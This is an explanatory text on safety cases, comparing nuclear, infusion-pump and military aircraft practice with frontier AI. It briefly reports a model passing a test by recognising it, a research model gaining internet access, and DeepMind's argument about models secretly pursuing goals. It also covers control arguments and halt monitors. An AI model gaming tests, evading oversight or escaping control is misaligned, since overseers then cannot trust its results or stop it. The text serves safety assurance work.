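This objection applies to some claims more than others. An auditor can check today whether the medicines assistant gave an unsafe dose in 3,000 conversations, whether the maker reported every run, and whether patients use the version it tested. But even with complete access and unlimited time, no auditor can yet certify that a general-purpose model will never resist its developers. Cotra adds that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove, and without such a claim an auditor has little to test.

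## Safety cases: arguing from the records to a release decision

In some industries, companies have to give outsiders a safety case to test. This is a structured document that claims a system is safe enough for a stated use, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of military aircraft and cars now use them too.

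In the traceability matrix for the hypothetical medicines assistant, the row for kidney failure records only a test and a pass. It doesn't include the reasons for thinking that 3,000 conversations are enough, that simulated patients are a good guide to real ones, or that a rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. Somebody has to make these judgements before releasing the product, and writing them down in a safety case lets a regulator dispute them.

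### A safety case for the medicines assistant

Suppose the maker has now tested version 3.2 on 3,000 new kidney cases and found no unsafe doses. A very short safety case, with invented entries, might look like this.

| Part | Statement | Record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Version 3.2 is safe enough to offer to adults at home, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 kidney patients will get an unsafe dose | Release decision, with names and any objections |
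| Supporting claim: behaviour | When kidney patients answer its question truthfully, the assistant gives fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them an unsafe dose | Test record for the 3,000 new cases |
| Supporting claim: version | Patients will use the version the maker tested, and the maker will notice if the supplier changes the model | Configuration fingerprint, supplier contract, nightly tests |
| Supporting claim: limit | A rate below 1 in 1,000 is acceptable for this product | Risk limit signed before testing, with pharmacists' reasons |
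| Unanswered doubt | Real patients may not answer truthfully | Study in which 2 in 100 kidney patients wrongly answered "no" |

All three supporting claims could be true and the main claim still false, because of the patients who wrongly answer "no".

The matrix listed this problem as a remaining risk. In the safety case, it means the main claim doesn't follow from the test result, so the maker can't justify a release until it resolves the problem. The maker could take kidney results from patients' medical records instead of asking for them. It would then need another supporting claim, with evidence, that the records are complete and up to date. Or it could claim less and offer the assistant only through kidney clinics.

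Specialists call a doubt like this a defeater. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as the patient study does. Others remove the reason for believing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues studied an example of the second kind, in which a model passes a test because it recognises the test.

### The FDA's request to infusion pump makers

Infusion pumps deliver drugs or nutrients into the body at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including deaths, and makers issued 87 recalls. Common problems included software errors, confusing controls, failed alarms and flat batteries. The FDA concluded that makers could avoid many of the injuries by checking their designs better. In April 2010 it drafted guidance that asked for safety cases. According to FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), the agency completed a trial of the format before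 writing the final guidance, which it published in December 2014.

A submission to the FDA for an infusion pump starts with the claim that the pump deals adequately with its hazards, for its intended users and setting. The maker divides this claim into narrower ones until a test result or an analysis can support each. The FDA lists four general hazards (delivery errors, the wrong drug, contamination and physical injury) and dozens of possible causes. For example, if a pump hangs too high, gravity can push extra drug into the patient. Nurses may also ignore a warning that appears too often.

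In an invented entry, the maker claims that a stuck key can't cause an overdose. It argues that the pump ignores any key held down for more than two seconds and asks the nurse to confirm the dose. Its evidence is a test of the key and a study with nurses. Once the argument is written out, a reviewer can see that the confirmation helps only if nurses read the dose before they press "yes", and can check whether the study measured that.

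After reviewing safety cases for infusion pumps, the FDA advised manufacturers to argue separately that their list of hazards is complete, and to justify each pass mark. It also checks the arguments against reports from pumps already in use. AI regulators could do the same, for example by comparing a developer's claim that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests with reported incidents.

It is much harder to tell whether patients benefited. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* lists the guidance as an accomplishment, but publishing guidance does not alone prevent injuries. Serious recalls continued. In 2020 the manufacturer BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris pumps because of software and system errors, after reports of 55 injuries and one death. But hospitals had been using Alaris pumps long before the guidance, so the recall is weak evidence about pumps whose makers wrote a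 safety case from the start.

### Versions for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal does not cover companies that build products on those models, such as the maker of the medicines assistant.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments a developer might use: that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that it could but safeguards prevent it (control), or that it could but people can rely on it not to (trustworthiness). Inability arguments stop working as models become more capable, so developers increasingly need the other two, which are harder to test.

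Three kinds of document ask a developer to write down arguments like these.

| Document | What the developer writes | Who has to write it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template from the UK AI Security Institute | Why the model could not give hackers serious help | Nobody; it is a research example | Anyone the developer shows it to |
| Model report under the EU code of practice | Why the most serious risks are acceptable, what could undermine that reasoning, and how the company decided to go ahead | Companies that sign the code, for their most capable models | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
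| OpenAI's safety cases | An evidence-based argument about the risks of training or using a model | OpenAI's staff, under company policy | OpenAI's reviewers, and outsiders by agreement |

The UK institute, AISI, began sketching safety cases in 2024, focusing on models that might escape human control. Its hacking template starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides this into two claims: the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. AISI calls the template a proof of concept. A full safety case would also need arguments that, for instance, the company has a sound safety culture and trained staff.

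Feakins and colleagues found a gap in the template, which supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. Suppose ten experts spend two weeks with a model and find no new kind of attack. The developer still has to argue that they would have found one if the model were capable of it.

The EU's model report comes closest to a compulsory safety case, although it is required only of companies that choose to sign the code. The developer has to justify accepting each serious risk, state its safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which means naming some of its own defeaters. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, without the redactions companies make for the public. The developer has to update the report if the justification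 weakens.

A report written for release can come too late for risks that arise during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law, applies to released models. It also applies to internal use in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Eight days later it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that structured safety documents should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models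 hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further by introducing safety cases. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also reported that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A safety case could cite this as evidence that staff can stop a misbehaving model, but the order might come hours after the misbehaviour began. The developer would therefore need separate evidence of how quickly its monitors detect misbehaviour.

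### Setting out to prove that a system is safe

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that they can release it because the tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they argue mainly from design decisions that made an accident less likely. For the medicines assistant, one such decision was to put the dose control in a separate program. OpenAI's earlier reviews answer part of this criticism, provided a bad result can still change how the company trains the model.

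Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and can nearly always find some. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer trying to prove the medicines assistant safe might write clear questions about kidney dosing, while one looking for fatal errors is more likely to test a patient who mentions dialysis only once, while complaining about the weather.

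Leveson cited the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, but the people involved assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway and treated it as paperwork. BAE handed over the safety case with 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.

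Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases.

### Writing down the doubts

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offered a more practical reply to Leveson. They want engineers to search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and to ask how well each piece of evidence would support the opposite claim. Answering textbook questions without a failure would be weak evidence by this standard, because a dangerous assistant might do the same. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers recording defeaters for real systems.

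The maker also has to record why it dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form with the reason, the assumptions behind it and the possible harm. For the medicines assistant, an entry might read: "We dismissed this doubt because clinic staff enter the kidney result. We assume the result is less than three months old." If a clinic later reports older results, a reviewer knows which doubt to reopen.

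BAE had listed most of the Nimrod's hazards as open or unclassified, so written doubts would have helped only if somebody had acted on them. A regulator could reduce this problem by refusing to accept a release while a serious defeater is open. A company can also make its safety case look stronger by filling it with weak objections that it can easily answer, so someone outside the company needs to supply some of the doubts.

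### Independent challenge

A team led by Stephen Barrett tried this on Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months.

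*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case as unusually explicit but reports serious gaps. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on the release. The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within the AI laboratory or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

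The reviewers also disputed the premise that causing harm on this scale requires skilled concealment. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both changes passed through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

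The review took four person-months and found a weak premise that more testing of Gemini would not have revealed. But the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company.

An outside reviewer also has to read the reports behind a safety case. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, had supported BAE's safety case without reading BAE's reports. This is one argument for creating a public body to inspect auditors, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

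### Putting a number on confidence

A release decision would be easier if the safety case came with a figure, such as 95% confidence that the main claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate one for a small part of AISI's hacking template. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

The developer would therefore need 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence overall. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be only about 70%. A full safety case has many more components, and some of them concern future events, such as what attackers will try next year.

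The maker of the medicines assistant would have the same problem. Its test of 3,000 cases without a failure supports the claim about behaviour with 95% statistical confidence. Reaching 99.3% would take nearly 5,000 cases without a failure, and that confidence level would still account only for chance in which cases were selected.

Separate lines of argument for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If a test and a clinic study each give 90% confidence, and their failures are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both use the same table of safe doses, one mistake in the table could undermine both.

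Barrett and colleagues also asked language models to estimate the probabilities in place of a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate. They found credible numbers hard to obtain, but thought trying to obtain them improved the safety case by showing which doubts mattered most. *Defeater Cards* warns that companies can manipulate confidence figures to create "an illusion of rigor". A regulator would do better to use such figures to decide which doubts to investigate first than to set a pass mark for them.

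### Whether the person who signs understands the case

In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. Language models can now produce a coherent one that nobody at the company has thought through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that the person who approves a release should have to demonstrate their understanding. The approver would explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

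A regulator could ask the assistant's head of product what happens to the rate of unsafe doses if a clinic's kidney results are six months old. Someone who had only signed the document would struggle to answer. The proposal is at an early stage. It includes such tests for a fictional robot company, but they were not tried on real decision-makers.

They also found that developers do not currently provide a safety case for the foundation model itself, though customers would benefit from one they could build into their own. The maker of the medicines assistant could use such a document to check which of the supplier's claims its own argument depends on.
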